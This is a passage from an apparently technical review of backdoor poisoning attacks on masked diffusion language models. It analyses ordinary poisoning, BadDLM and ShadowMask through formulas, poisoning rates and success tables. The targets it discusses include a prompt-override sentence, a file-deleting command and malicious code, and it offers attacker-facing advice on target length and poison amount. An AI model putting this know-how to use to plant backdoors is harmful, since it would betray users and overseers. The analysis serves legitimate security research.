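Cao and colleagues tested ordinary poisoning on a much smaller model, with 139 million parameters. They used two datasets, WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and OpenWebText (web pages). Each training example consisted of a 254-token input and a 254-token output. To poison an example, they inserted the trigger at a random point in the input and put the target at the start of the output.

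There were two pairs of triggers and targets. The trigger "scooted" was paired with an eleven-word sentence that tells a model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt, and "smirked" was paired with a short command that deletes the user's files.

They planted each pair in two ways. First, they trained the model from scratch on the poisoned collection for 75,000 updates, with 256 examples per update. Second, they fine-tuned a model already trained on clean text for up to 25,000 more updates, changing only the input embedding, the output projection and the last two of its twelve layers. These parts together hold about 45 percent of the parameters.

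In each test, the model received the trigger and a separator between the two halves, and all other positions started masked. An output counted as a success only if its first tokens matched the target exactly. Cao and colleagues generated 128 outputs for each main result. Without the trigger, the model never produced the target.

| Text collection | Target | Training | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
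|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Sentence | From scratch | 0% | 63.3% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| OpenWebText | Sentence | From scratch | 0% | 93.4% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| WikiText-103 | Command | From scratch | 9.4% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 96.9% |
| OpenWebText | Command | From scratch | 0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 98.4% |
| WikiText-103 | Sentence | Partly fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 3.9% | 41.0% |
| OpenWebText | Sentence | Partly fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 41.8% |
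| WikiText-103 | Command | Partly fine-tuned | 0.8% | 37.2% | 78.1% | 91.4% |
| OpenWebText | Command | Partly fine-tuned | 0% | 24.2% | 84.4% | 90.6% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.1 percent, the attack failed almost completely in every setting. Training from scratch involved 19.2 million examples, counting repeats, so the model processed about 19,000 poisoned examples even at this rate. LLaDA-V had learned to refuse from 4,000, so too little repetition does not explain the failure.

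At poisoning rates of 0.5 percent or more, training from scratch always produced a working backdoor, with success rates from 63.3 to 98.4 percent. But success did not always rise with the poisoning rate. For the sentence on OpenWebText, it fell from 93.4 to 71.9 percent when the rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. With 128 outputs per result, sampling chance could explain a difference of about 9 points, but not 21. The training runs probably differed too, and Cao and colleagues don't report repeating any of them.

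The target mattered much more with partial fine-tuning. The command still worked at least 78 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and on OpenWebText it did slightly better than with training from scratch. The sentence almost never appeared at that rate, and appeared only about 41 percent of the time at a rate of 2.5 percent. It's unclear whether the shorter training or the frozen layers caused this, because both changed at once. Cao and colleagues chose the frozen layers to represent an attacker with little computing power. A victim of ordinary data poisoning would choose their own training method, so these results may not apply to them.

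The poisoned models also seemed to write somewhat worse text. Cao and colleagues measured this with generative perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here GPT-2 Large, assigns the generated text a lower probability. Models trained from scratch with ordinary poisoning scored between 12.4 and 15.0, compared with 11.7 for the clean model on WikiText-103 and 11.2 on OpenWebText.

Much of that gap may have other causes. The clean models trained for longer, with 100,000 updates on WikiText-103 and 200,000 on OpenWebText. Even with only 0.1 percent of the WikiText-103 training examples poisoned, the model trained on the sentence scored 14.9 and the one trained on the command scored 12.5. For the command, the paper also lists the same perplexity for both datasets at 1 percent poison, and again at 2.5 percent, which looks like a copying error.

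### The shortest and longest targets

Cao and colleagues then tested how target length affects the attack. They trained from scratch on WikiText-103 with 1 percent poison and used four targets for each trigger.

| Target length | Success with "smirked" | Success with "scooted" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.6% | 0% |
| 5 tokens | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| 26 tokens | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| 36 tokens | 53.1% | 24.2% |

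The eleven-word sentence fits the pattern, with 93.4 percent at this rate on the same collection. Ordinary poisoning therefore worked well for targets of 5 to 26 tokens and poorly outside that range.

The low figures for the longest target partly reflect the strict test, which counts a single wrong token out of 36 as a failure. If token errors were independent, success rates of 53 and 24 percent would correspond to per-token accuracies of 98.3 and 96.1 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but many of the failed outputs could still have contained most of the target. An output with a few wrong words could still spread a false claim, though it would be useless to an attacker who needs an exact command.

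The one-token target needs only one correct word at the start of the output, so the strict test can't explain its failure. The backdoor didn't form, even though the altered-masking attack planted the same word with success rates of 87.5 and 100 percent. A single word is a tiny part of a 254-token output, so it adds little to the training loss.

The results from Zhai and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. The brand name was the shortest of their four targets, and with plain fine-tuning it had the lowest success rate on both models. But the model also had to work the name into a sensible recommendation, so length may not be the reason. Attacks with short targets can also succeed. The attack that made LLaDA-V call a dog a boat also depended on one word, and it usually worked, though at a higher poisoning rate.

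### What "unreliable" can fairly mean

Cao and colleagues describe ordinary poisoning, their baseline, as less effective than their results show. They refer to its "poor performance" and say that it "still struggles" at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, ten times the rate at which their own attack nearly always succeeds. In their discussion of limitations, they call it "ineffective" against masked diffusion language models. Yet it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in 7 of the 32 settings in their main tables, and more than 60 percent of the time in half of them. At the 1 percent rate, its success with training from scratch was between 71.9 and 93.4 percent.

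"Ineffective" fits only some of the results: those for all eight settings with 0.1 percent poison, for the one-token target, and for the sentence target after partial fine-tuning with up to 1 percent poison. Earlier in the paper, Cao and colleagues say more accurately that ordinary poisoning makes it difficult to establish a *reliable* link between trigger and target. Their figures support this, because success changed sharply with the target and the type of training, and sometimes dropped when they added poison.

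This is a handicap for an attacker who can only supply data. They could test the attack on a public model such as LLaDA, but they wouldn't know how long the victim will train the model, which weights will change, or how much other data will dilute the poison. They could improve their chances by choosing a target of moderate length and supplying more poison, but they could not count on a particular success rate.

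An unreliable backdoor can still harm the victim, for example by making the model add a malicious command to half of the programs it writes when the trigger is present. An attacker who can send prompts can also try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time.

The results also don't establish that ordinary poisoning works on images but fails on text, because the experiments differed in other ways. Wan and colleagues trained for more epochs than Zhai and colleagues and used far more poison than Cao and colleagues, who ran their baseline on a model about a sixtieth the size of LLaDA. Cao and colleagues also attacked LLaDA-8B-Instruct with altered masking but ran no ordinary-poisoning baseline on it, so the only baseline results for large text models come from Zhai and colleagues.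 Nobody appears to have repeated either set of baselines. In November, Wang and colleagues, whose team includes members of both groups, tested only the altered-masking attacks.

Cao and colleagues cite the weakness of ordinary poisoning to justify assuming that an attacker controls the training run, but their own results suggest that such control isn't always necessary. When they trained the small model from scratch, poisoning one example in 200 made it produce the attacker's text at least 63 percent of the time.

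## Attacks that also change how training text is masked

The two teams that found ordinary poisoning unreliable on text models each built an attack that also changes the masking. Zhai and colleagues built BadDLM, and Cao and colleagues built ShadowMask. Both attacks require control of the training run, because someone who only supplies data cannot change how the training code masks it.

We can still learn about ordinary poisoning from these attacks. If poisoning produces a reliable backdoor with altered masking but not with standard masking, the model must be able to learn the backdoor. We would then need to explain how standard masking hinders this learning.

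### Hiding the target words more often

BadDLM more often masks the words that carry the planted behaviour, such as "boat" in the earlier example. Zhai and colleagues first identify these words in each poisoned response. They use a text search to find the brand name and a dictionary of hostile words to find those that create the hostile tone. For targets without fixed wording, they use GPT-5 to identify the relevant tokens.

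They then give more weight to training passes that hide more of these target tokens. Suppose a response has *n* target tokens and a pass at mask ratio *t* hides *k* of them. The loss for that pass gets the weight

$$w=\frac{e^{\lambda k}}{\left(1-t+te^{\lambda}\right)^{n}}$$

where λ is a constant that the attacker chooses. The denominator keeps the average weight at one for every mask ratio. Clean examples have no target tokens, so their weight is always one.

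Very uneven weights can make training erratic, because a few passes dominate each update. Zhai and colleagues prove that the attacker can do without them. Weighting the loss is equivalent, on average, to leaving it unweighted and drawing the masks from a new distribution. This distribution masks ordinary tokens with probability *t*, as before, and target tokens with the higher probability

$$t_\lambda=\frac{te^{\lambda}}{1-t+te^{\lambda}}$$

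The proof is short. Under standard masking, the probability of a particular set of masks is a product with one factor per token, *t* for a masked token and 1 − *t* for a visible one. The weight multiplies the factor of each masked target token by $e^\lambda$ and divides the factor of every target token, masked or visible, by $1-t+te^\lambda$. The two possible factors for a target token then add up to one again, so they are proper probabilities, and the one for masking is $t_\lambda$. The odds of masking a target token have grown by a factor of $e^\lambda$, which means that the log-odds have risen by the same constant at every mask ratio:

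$$\log\frac{t_\lambda}{1-t_\lambda}=\log\frac{t}{1-t}+\lambda$$

The main experiments used a λ of 1.8. At a mask ratio of 0.5, the odds of masking an ordinary token are one to one. Multiplying them by $e^{1.8}$ gives odds of about 6.05 to one, or a probability of 6.05/7.05 ≈ 0.86. Training at that ratio would hide "boat" in about 86 percent of passes and each of the other words in 50 percent.

Averaged over all mask ratios, BadDLM hides each target token in about 77 percent of passes, compared with 50 percent under standard masking, so the token enters the loss roughly one and a half times as often. That increase is modest for an attack that about doubles the success rate of plain fine-tuning. The effect on whole phrases is larger, since standard masking hides every token of a five-token target in one pass out of six and BadDLM does so in nearly half. The network can often complete a partly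 visible phrase without using the trigger, but when the whole phrase is hidden, as it is at the start of generation, the trigger is the main clue that the phrase belongs there.

The pattern of the masks may explain more of BadDLM's success than the extra exposure to the target words does, but Zhai and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Ordinary poisoning for eight epochs instead of five would expose the model to the target words about as much as BadDLM does. If it were still much less successful, the pattern of the masks would have to be responsible.

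### How well BadDLM works

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, BadDLM produced the planted behaviour on 90.5 to 94.8 percent of triggered prompts, across all four behaviours and both models, LLaDA and Dream. On six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, neither model's clean score fell by more than 0.2 points.

The attack also worked when Zhai and colleagues trained all of LLaDA's weights instead of using LoRA, with success rates between 90.8 and 92.7 percent. With a trigger made of several separate words that must all appear in the prompt, the attack succeeded between 86.3 and 91.2 percent of the time. The team also trained the base version of LLaDA, which has had no instruction tuning, to continue triggered text in the style of the Bible. That backdoor worked about 93 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

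Wang and colleagues tested the released BadDLM models on the first 100 of the original test prompts for each behaviour, with a different language model as the judge, and measured success rates between 87 and 100 percent. This confirms that the released models contain working backdoors, but it isn't an independent replication of the attack because they reused the original weights and prompts.

They retrained the malicious-code backdoor with other triggers, including the common word "given" at the front of the prompt. With "given" as the trigger, the backdoor succeeded 92 percent of the time and never activated on the 100 clean prompts. About 23 percent of the clean coding instructions used in training contain "given", so the model had probably learned to react to the word's position as well as the word.

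Zhai and colleagues varied λ on LLaDA and found that the results depend heavily on it. The first row below is their plain fine-tuning baseline.

| λ | Brand name | Hostile tone | Harmful compliance | Malicious code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.5% | 42.4% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.4% | 40.8% | 28.4% | 76.9% | 65.5 |
| 1.0 | 53.6% | 66.8% | 56.7% | 86.5% | 65.3–65.4 |
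| 1.5 | 84.2% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 94.6% | 65.3–65.4 |
| 1.8 | 91.2% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 65.3–65.4 |
| 2.0 | 91.2% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 65.2–65.3 |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 93.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% | 63.8–65.2 |
| 4.0 | 90.9% | 90.8% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 62.8–65.1 |

At a λ of 0.5, training hides each target token in about 58 percent of passes instead of 50 percent, so success rates should be slightly above the baseline. The rate for the brand name fits this expectation, and the rate for the hostile tone nearly does. But the rate for malicious code is more than 24 points above the baseline, and the rate for harmful compliance is well below it. Such a small change in masking is unlikely to have caused both differences.

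The cause is unclear because the sweep has no run at zero, where BadDLM should match the baseline. Chance may play a part. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the released malicious-code backdoor succeeded 100 percent of the time and a retrained version 82 percent, though the two versions' training settings may have differed.

All four success rates are also identical, to a tenth of a point, at 1.8 and 2.0. Four pairs of separately trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one row may repeat the other's figures by mistake. The main trend still holds, since all four rates rise steadily from 0.5 to 1.8, but these oddities make the size of BadDLM's advantage over ordinary poisoning uncertain, especially for harmful compliance.

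Raising λ above 2.0 brings the attack no further benefit and starts to damage the model. At a λ of 4 and a mask ratio of 0.5, training masks target tokens 98 percent of the time, so the network gets little training in filling in the rest of a response around visible target tokens. It has to do this during generation once the first target tokens are in place. This might be why harmful compliance, whose target tokens make up the step-by-step structure of the answer, suffers most.

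### Putting the trigger in place of the mask

BadDLM changes how often training hides a token, whereas ShadowMask changes what replaces it. In poisoned examples, hidden tokens turn into the trigger word instead of the mask, either always or in a chosen share of cases. Suppose the response is "The answer is boat.", the trigger is "scooted", and training hides the second and third tokens. If the trigger always replaces the mask, the network receives

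> The scooted scooted boat .

and has to restore "answer" and "is". In general, each token of a poisoned example has three possible fates:

$$x^i \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} x^i & \text{with probability } 1-t\\ \text{trigger} & \text{with probability } t\rho\\ \text{mask} & \text{with probability } t(1-\rho)\end{cases}$$

The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the trigger's share. When *t* reaches 1, the example contains only trigger tokens and masks, whereas standard masking would leave only masks.

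The idea comes from attacks on image generators. *TooBad* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image diffusion models, describes BadDiffusion and a similar attack called TrojDiff as adding a little of the trigger at each diffusion step. ShadowMask inserts the trigger into text by changing the end state, so the expected number of triggers grows as the original text disappears. Two of BadDiffusion's three authors, Sheng-Yen Chou and Pin-Yu Chen, also worked on ShadowMask.

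The loss changes very little. With mask ratios drawn uniformly, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M\cup G}\log p_\theta\left(x^i\mid z_t\right)\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the corrupted example, *M* is the set of positions that hold a mask, and *G* is the set where the trigger has replaced the original token. Each of these positions adds the usual cross-entropy, with the usual factor of 1/*t*. Cao and colleagues derive this formula from the same likelihood bound that gives the standard loss. Setting ρ to zero empties *G* and restores standard training, which the attack uses for all clean examples.

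### Near-total success, with exceptions

Cao and colleagues tested ShadowMask on the 139-million-parameter model and the trigger-target pairs that they used for their ordinary-poisoning baseline. These are the success rates on WikiText-103:

| Target | Training | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | From scratch | 78.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Command | From scratch | 98.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |
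| Sentence | Partly fine-tuned | 90.0% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Command | Partly fine-tuned | 34.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

The paper reports "near-100%" success when training from scratch with only 0.1 percent poison. This is accurate for the command, which also reached 100 percent on OpenWebText, but the sentence reached only 78.9 percent on WikiText-103. Even that is far above ordinary poisoning, which never exceeded 9.4 percent at the same poison rate.

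The results for partial fine-tuning are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Cao and colleagues write that ShadowMask needs 1 percent poison to reach 100 percent success with partial fine-tuning, but it reached 100 percent in only one of the four settings. On OpenWebText, success did not exceed 93.8 percent at any poisoning rate. At 0.1 percent poison, success ranged from 34.4 to 90.0 percent across the four settings.

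Poisoning more of the training data did not always make the attack more successful either. For the command trained from scratch, success fell when the poisoning rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent, from 100 to 95.7 percent on WikiText-103 and from 100 to 92.9 percent on OpenWebText. With ordinary poisoning, success also sometimes fell as the rate rose, and the drops were larger.

ShadowMask was much less sensitive than ordinary poisoning to the length of the target. It produced the 36-token targets every time with both triggers, whereas ordinary poisoning often failed. ShadowMask's success rate was at least 87.5 percent at every length.

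ShadowMask made models only slightly worse on normal text, but it did not always do less damage than ordinary poisoning, although Cao and colleagues say it does consistently better on this too. One of their measures is validation perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts unseen real text better. For the command on OpenWebText, models trained from scratch with at least 0.5 percent poison scored between 7.3 and 7.5 with ShadowMask and between 7.1 and 7.2 with ordinary poisoning. The clean model, which trained for longer, scored 6.4.

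The most realistic test used LLaDA-8B-Instruct and the Alpaca instructions. The fine-tuned model produced the planted sentence on every triggered prompt. A language model graded its answers to 256 clean prompts, and 82.0 percent passed, compared with 85.3 percent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The difference is about eight answers and could be due to chance. A version with an emoji as the trigger also succeeded every time and passed on 82.8 percent of clean prompts.

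Wang and colleagues later trained ShadowMask backdoors into four models, including LLaDA and Dream, at a 1 percent poisoning rate. They planted eight trigger-target pairs in each model. Average success rates were between 96 and 99 percent, and the backdoors never activated on clean prompts. They also counted partial or paraphrased versions of the target as successes, so the test was more lenient than the exact match used for the small model. The attack works on large models, at least for fixed text. Nobody has published a test of ShadowMask with a target that has no fixed wording, such as a hostile tone.

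### The theory describes a different situation

Cao and colleagues attribute ShadowMask's success to a separate path from trigger-filled text to the target. Their results don't fit this explanation very well.

In the theory, the trigger is a special symbol outside the normal vocabulary, like the mask, and the network never predicts it. The experiments on the small model instead use "scooted" and "smirked", which are ordinary vocabulary words. The derivation doesn't strictly apply to them unless the network is prevented from predicting them, and then the model can't use them in normal writing. The mismatch probably matters little in practice because the words are rare. Wang and colleagues also chose rare words as triggers, so that each would act almost like a new token.

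A more serious mismatch is that the theory and the tests start generation from different sequences. The theory starts from the mixture of triggers and masks that training ends in, which would be all triggers when ρ is one, as it is in all the small-model experiments. But the tests start from masks, with a single trigger fixed at a random place in the input. When ρ is one, poisoned training examples contain no masks, so the network was never trained to produce the target from them. The backdoor works anyway, and the derivation doesn't explain why.

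The attack depends on this unexplained step. Someone who downloads the model runs the normal decoder, which starts from masks. An attacker can get a trigger into the prompt but cannot replace the masks in the response. A backdoor that worked only from the theory's starting point would therefore not threaten ordinary users.

A simpler explanation is that the network learns to produce the target whenever the trigger appears anywhere in the text. ShadowMask gives it many triggers to learn from, because a half-corrupted example of 512 tokens contains about 250 copies. If so, the model learns the same kind of link between trigger and target that ordinary poisoning is meant to create.

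Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They masked the trigger in the prompt at successive points during decoding and measured how much the model's predictions for the response changed. In a LLaDA model with a ShadowMask backdoor, the trigger had its greatest effect within the first 8 of 128 steps on 98 of 100 prompts. The same was true for two BadDLM backdoors on 99 and 86 of 100 prompts. After 16 steps, the effect had fallen to between 2 and 7 percent of its initial value in all three models. Both attacks therefore seem to act mainly through the first few predictions, while the response is still mostly masked.

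Cao and colleagues also found that ShadowMask succeeded every time with anything from 32 to 1,024 decoding steps, as one would expect if the first predictions largely determine the outcome.

Two experiments could test the proposed mechanism more directly. One would start generation from a sequence filled with triggers, as in the theory, and compare the success rate with that of a single trigger among masks. The other would vary ρ, which Wang and colleagues also set to one. There are therefore no published results for an actual mixture of triggers and masks, which the theory is based on.

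### A trigger that training never hides

ShadowMask may also have had an advantage on the small model that is largely unrelated to a new path to the target. The published training algorithm corrupts every position in the sequence, including the input half, which contains the trigger. If the experiments followed this algorithm, ordinary poisoning hid the trigger as often as any other word.

At a mask ratio of 0.9, which is close to that at the start of generation, the trigger would have been visible in only one pass out of ten. In the other nine, the network would have had to predict the attacker's text without the one word that distinguishes a poisoned example from a clean one. ShadowMask with ρ = 1 avoids this problem because corrupting the trigger produces another copy of it.

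This could account for much of the gap between ShadowMask and ordinary poisoning, particularly at low poisoning rates. But the problem doesn't arise during instruction fine-tuning, because the prompt stays visible in every pass. The small-model results therefore probably overstate how much an attacker needs altered masking for instruction fine-tuning, which is the more common situation.

The comparison by Zhai and colleagues is more relevant to instruction tuning. Their prompts were always visible, and BadDLM still did about twice as well as plain fine-tuning, although the baseline may have been undertrained. The equivalent test for ShadowMask would be to fine-tune LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the same poisoned Alpaca examples with standard masking.

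## Whether diffusion training makes a backdoor harder to learn than next-token training

The three teams that built attacks disagree about whether masked diffusion makes a backdoor harder to learn. Wan and colleagues report that a poisoning method designed for autoregressive models works on diffusion models with the loss unchanged. Zhai and colleagues argue that random masking weakens the link between trigger and target. Cao and colleagues argue that ordinary poisoning creates no reliable path from trigger to target because it doesn't change the masking process.

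All three claims could be true at once. Wan and colleagues showed that ordinary poisoning can work when at least 10 percent of the examples are poisoned, and that could be true even if diffusion models needed several times as much poison as autoregressive ones. The other two claims are about how efficiently a model learns. Testing them fully would require training an autoregressive model on the same poisoned data, which none of the three teams did. However, the dilution claim depends partly on the training loss, so a calculation can test that part.

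### The average training signal is the same

Zhai and colleagues point out that standard masking does not control which target tokens are hidden, so in many passes the network can use the visible part of the target as a clue and learns little about the trigger. But next-token training has a similar weakness, because the network can use earlier target tokens to help predict every target token after the first.

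The papers do not compare the two kinds of training on this point, but the calculation is short. Suppose the target has *K* tokens and the prompt always stays visible. Each target token has an average weight of one, as in next-token training. The part of this weight that comes from passes in which all *K* target tokens are hidden is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\cdot t^K\,dt = \frac{1}{K}$$

These parts add up to one over all *K* tokens. In next-token training, if the target opens the response, the model has to predict the first target token from the prompt alone, and that token also has a weight of one. Both kinds of training therefore give the same average weight to predictions that depend on the trigger, as long as the rest of the response doesn't help predict the target.

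The same holds when part of the target is visible. For each number of visible target tokens, from none to *K* − 1, the total weight is one in both kinds of training. This follows from a known property of the loss. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes masked diffusion models as any-order autoregressive models, which learn to predict tokens in every order, not only from left to right. Zhai and colleagues divide by the number of hidden tokens instead, but the share for a fully hidden target is still exactly 1/*K*.

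Masked diffusion differs from next-token training in how regularly the signal arrives. With a five-token target, next-token training provides a signal of weight one in every poisoned pass. Masked diffusion hides the whole target in only one poisoned pass out of six, but the five tokens then have a combined average weight of six. Zhai and colleagues trained in batches of 32 with one poisoned example in ten. About 58 percent of such batches would contain no example with a five-token target fully hidden, while only 3 percent would contain no poisoned example.

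An irregular signal can slow learning somewhat. Cao and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. If a weight received no other gradients, a gradient of size six on every sixth pass would move it about 40 percent as fast as a gradient of size one on every pass. In practice, ordinary tokens also affect the same weights, which narrows the gap. For instruction fine-tuning, where the prompt stays visible, random masking therefore seems to make a backdoor at most modestly harder to learn.

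### BadDLM changes two things at once

BadDLM hides target tokens more often than standard masking does, and its success seems to support the dilution claim. At a mask ratio of 0.5, standard masking hides all five tokens of a target in 3.1 percent of passes, compared with 46.5 percent under the setting Zhai and colleagues used in their main experiments.

But BadDLM also increases the total training on the target. Most of its extra masking happens at mask ratios below one half, where the factor 1/*t* is large. A target token's average weight therefore rises from 1 to about 2.2, although training hides it only about 1.5 times as often. For a five-token target, the weight from passes that hide the whole target rises from 1 to 3.7, and the weight from all other passes from 4 to 7.1. The increases are somewhat smaller with the loss that Zhai and colleagues used, because the extra hidden tokens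 also increase its divisor.

BadDLM's success is only weak evidence for the dilution claim, because doubling the loss on the target words might also strengthen a backdoor in an autoregressive model.

### When training can hide the trigger

The calculation comes out differently when training masks the prompt too, as it may have done in the small-model experiments by Cao and colleagues. The combined weight of passes that hide the whole target and show the trigger is

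$$K\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\cdot t^K(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

In next-token training on the same text, the trigger comes before the target and is always visible, so the corresponding weight is still one. Masked diffusion therefore provides 1/6 as much signal as next-token training for a five-token target and 1/37 as much for a 36-token target. This disadvantage is consistent with the finding that ordinary poisoning did worse on the longest targets than on medium ones.

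It also helps explain why ordinary poisoning failed when 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned. The small model processed roughly 19,000 poisoned examples at that rate. Counting each word as one token, only about 120 of them would have shown the trigger while hiding the whole eleven-word target sentence. An autoregressive model would have seen the trigger when predicting the first target word in all 19,000.

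Cao and colleagues claim that ordinary poisoning builds no reliable path from trigger to target. One concrete way to read this is that, if training masks the input, the model is rarely trained to predict a fully hidden target from a visible trigger. They also write that backdoor attacks on autoregressive models "fail to transfer effectively" to masked diffusion models. Their evidence is a single baseline on the small model, and the results on LLaDA-V and LaViDa show that this is not true in general.

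### The one-token target does not fit

Ordinary poisoning almost never produced the one-token target but usually produced the five-token one, which suggests that dilution is not the main problem. If it were, one-token targets should be the easiest to learn, because no other target token can reveal them. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the small model would have had to predict the one-token target with the trigger visible in about 32,000 passes. The corresponding figures for a fully hidden target are about 4,600 passes with five tokens and 140 with 36.

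The single word's small share of the total loss may matter more. With a longer target, passes that leave part of it visible can still strengthen its link with the trigger, as long as the network cannot yet predict the remaining words confidently. Zhai and colleagues also use "diluted" in this sense, for a few target tokens outnumbered by ordinary ones. But next-token training also adds up the loss over all tokens, so the same problem might arise when an autoregressive model is trained on a one-word target.

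The order in which the small model fills in its output may also matter. Cao and colleagues used a sampler that picks positions at random. On average, it reaches a single target position halfway through, when the model has already written much of the surrounding text. With five target positions, it reaches the first after an average of about a sixth of the process. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ShadowMask produced the one-token target with the same sampler.

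### Evidence from clean training

Masked diffusion models might also learn more slowly in general. Zhai and colleagues support their dilution claim by citing *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), which argues that masked training is hard because the model must learn to solve an exponential number of fill-in problems, many of them computationally intractable. But a fixed target is an easy case. A five-token target can have at least one token hidden in 31 ways, and whenever the trigger is visible, the right answer is the same in all of them. The difficulty could matter more for a target without fixed wording, such as a hostile tone.

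*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) is more relevant to training length. The researchers trained hundreds of models on limited amounts of clean text. Autoregressive models did better at first but soon stopped improving, while diffusion models kept gaining from repeated data and eventually overtook them. The researchers attribute this to the many token orders that diffusion models learn from.

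If backdoors follow the same pattern, diffusion models would learn them less well than next-token models in the five-epoch runs by Zhai and colleagues, but not in the 10- to 40-epoch runs by Wan and colleagues. That would explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. But the evidence for this pattern comes from general language ability, which may develop differently from a single rare association added during fine-tuning.

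Research on memorisation gives some support to the idea that diffusion models learn rare associations less well. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of a text and found that diffusion models revealed memorised personal information substantially less often than autoregressive ones. Completing a memorised address from the words before it is much like producing a target after a trigger. But a particular address may occur only a few times in the training data, while an attacker repeats the target hundreds of times, so the finding is mainly relevant to attacks with very little poison.

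Other research suggests that masking can help models use associations in both directions. Autoregressive models that learn "A is B" often fail when asked the reverse, and masked diffusion models fail much less often. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves under stated assumptions that training in one direction also improves predictions in the other, and experiments on LLaDA and Dream fit this explanation. This is of little direct use to an attacker, who needs only the direction from trigger to target, but it is evidence against the idea that random masking weakens associations in general.

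Zhai and colleagues suggest that diffusion models' tendency to generalise strongly could further dilute the backdoor. It could just as well help the attacker, who needs the backdoor to work on prompts unlike those in the training data.

### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have trained matched autoregressive and diffusion models on the same poisoned data. The nearest substitute is *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which tested standard poisoning methods on the autoregressive model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its backdoors produced biased recommendations, much like the brand-name backdoor in LLaDA and Dream. The table compares success rates at a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

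| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, trigger at the start of the prompt | 98.3% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 94.0% | 41.2% | 48.8% |

The autoregressive model learned the backdoor far better from only 100 poisoned examples than either diffusion model did from 400. This is the strongest sign so far that diffusion models are harder to backdoor. But the two studies used different data, targets and training settings, and any of these could account for a large part of the gap.

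Poisoning also had partial and uneven success on the autoregressive model, so such results are not unique to diffusion models. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the methods in *AutoBackdoor* succeeded only 52 to 61 percent of the time. When the trigger was at a random place in the prompt, success fell slightly, from 78.5 to 76.7 percent, as the poisoning rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

A matched test would take fairly little compute. Cao and colleagues ran all their experiments on two workstation GPUs, so others could train an autoregressive model of the same size on the same poisoned articles. The one-token target would be especially informative. If the autoregressive model learned it easily, something about masked training must have caused the diffusion model's failure. If the autoregressive model also failed, the target's small share of the loss would be the more likely cause. Covering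 the case where the prompt is always visible would require a second test with instruction data.

### Writing around the target

If the target comes well into the response, such as a malicious line in the middle of a program, an autoregressive model has to write everything before it without drifting from the planted behaviour. A masked diffusion model can generate the target first, then fill in the text before and after it.

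Whether this helps the attacker depends partly on the decoder. LLaDA's usual confidence-based decoder tends to fix a well-learned target early. Wan and colleagues expect a backdoored model to be highly confident in the planted response from the first step. If the backdoor is weak, the decoder may instead fix ordinary words first, leaving no room for the target.

The decoder can greatly change what a trained model produces. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, accuracy on Sudoku puzzles rose from 7 percent to nearly 90 percent when the model filled in the position it was most confident about first. Cao and colleagues filled positions in random order in their ordinary-poisoning tests, so the low success rates may partly reflect the decoder. They did not test whether the same poisoned models would produce the target more often with a confidence-based decoder.

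Diffusion models also encounter different masks in generation than in training, which could weaken a backdoor. *Stop Training for the Worst* points out that training masks are random, while the masks that remain during generation follow a structured pattern. For a response of 100 tokens, training hides every token in only about one pass out of 101, but generation always starts with every token hidden. An autoregressive model, by contrast, predicts the first response token from the same kind of context in training and generation. The mismatch in diffusion models may not matter much, because a tenth of each token's training weight comes from mask ratios above 0.9, where the response is almost fully hidden.

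### Fewer steps do not weaken ShadowMask

Cao and colleagues tested ShadowMask on a small model trained on OpenWebText with 2.5 percent poison. They generated 128 triggered outputs at each of six step counts from 32 to 1,024, and the attack succeeded every time.

The faster settings degraded ordinary text much more. Its generative perplexity rose from 10.7 with 1,024 steps to 22.3 with 32. With 32 steps, the sampler fills about 16 of the 512 positions at a time. It chooses these tokens independently, so they often fit together badly. This problem affects a fixed target much less if the model is nearly certain of every token in the target. Using fewer steps therefore makes the model worse for ordinary users without protecting them from this backdoor.

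The test covered only one ShadowMask model with a fixed target, and its success rate was already 100 percent, so the test could not have detected an improvement. Weaker backdoors may depend more on the number of sampling steps. Luo and colleagues prove that finer sampling makes a diffusion model more likely to reproduce its training text exactly, with autoregressive decoding as the limiting case. A model that produces its target only 41 percent of the time after ordinary poisoning might therefore produce it more often with more steps.

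### How much the first step decides

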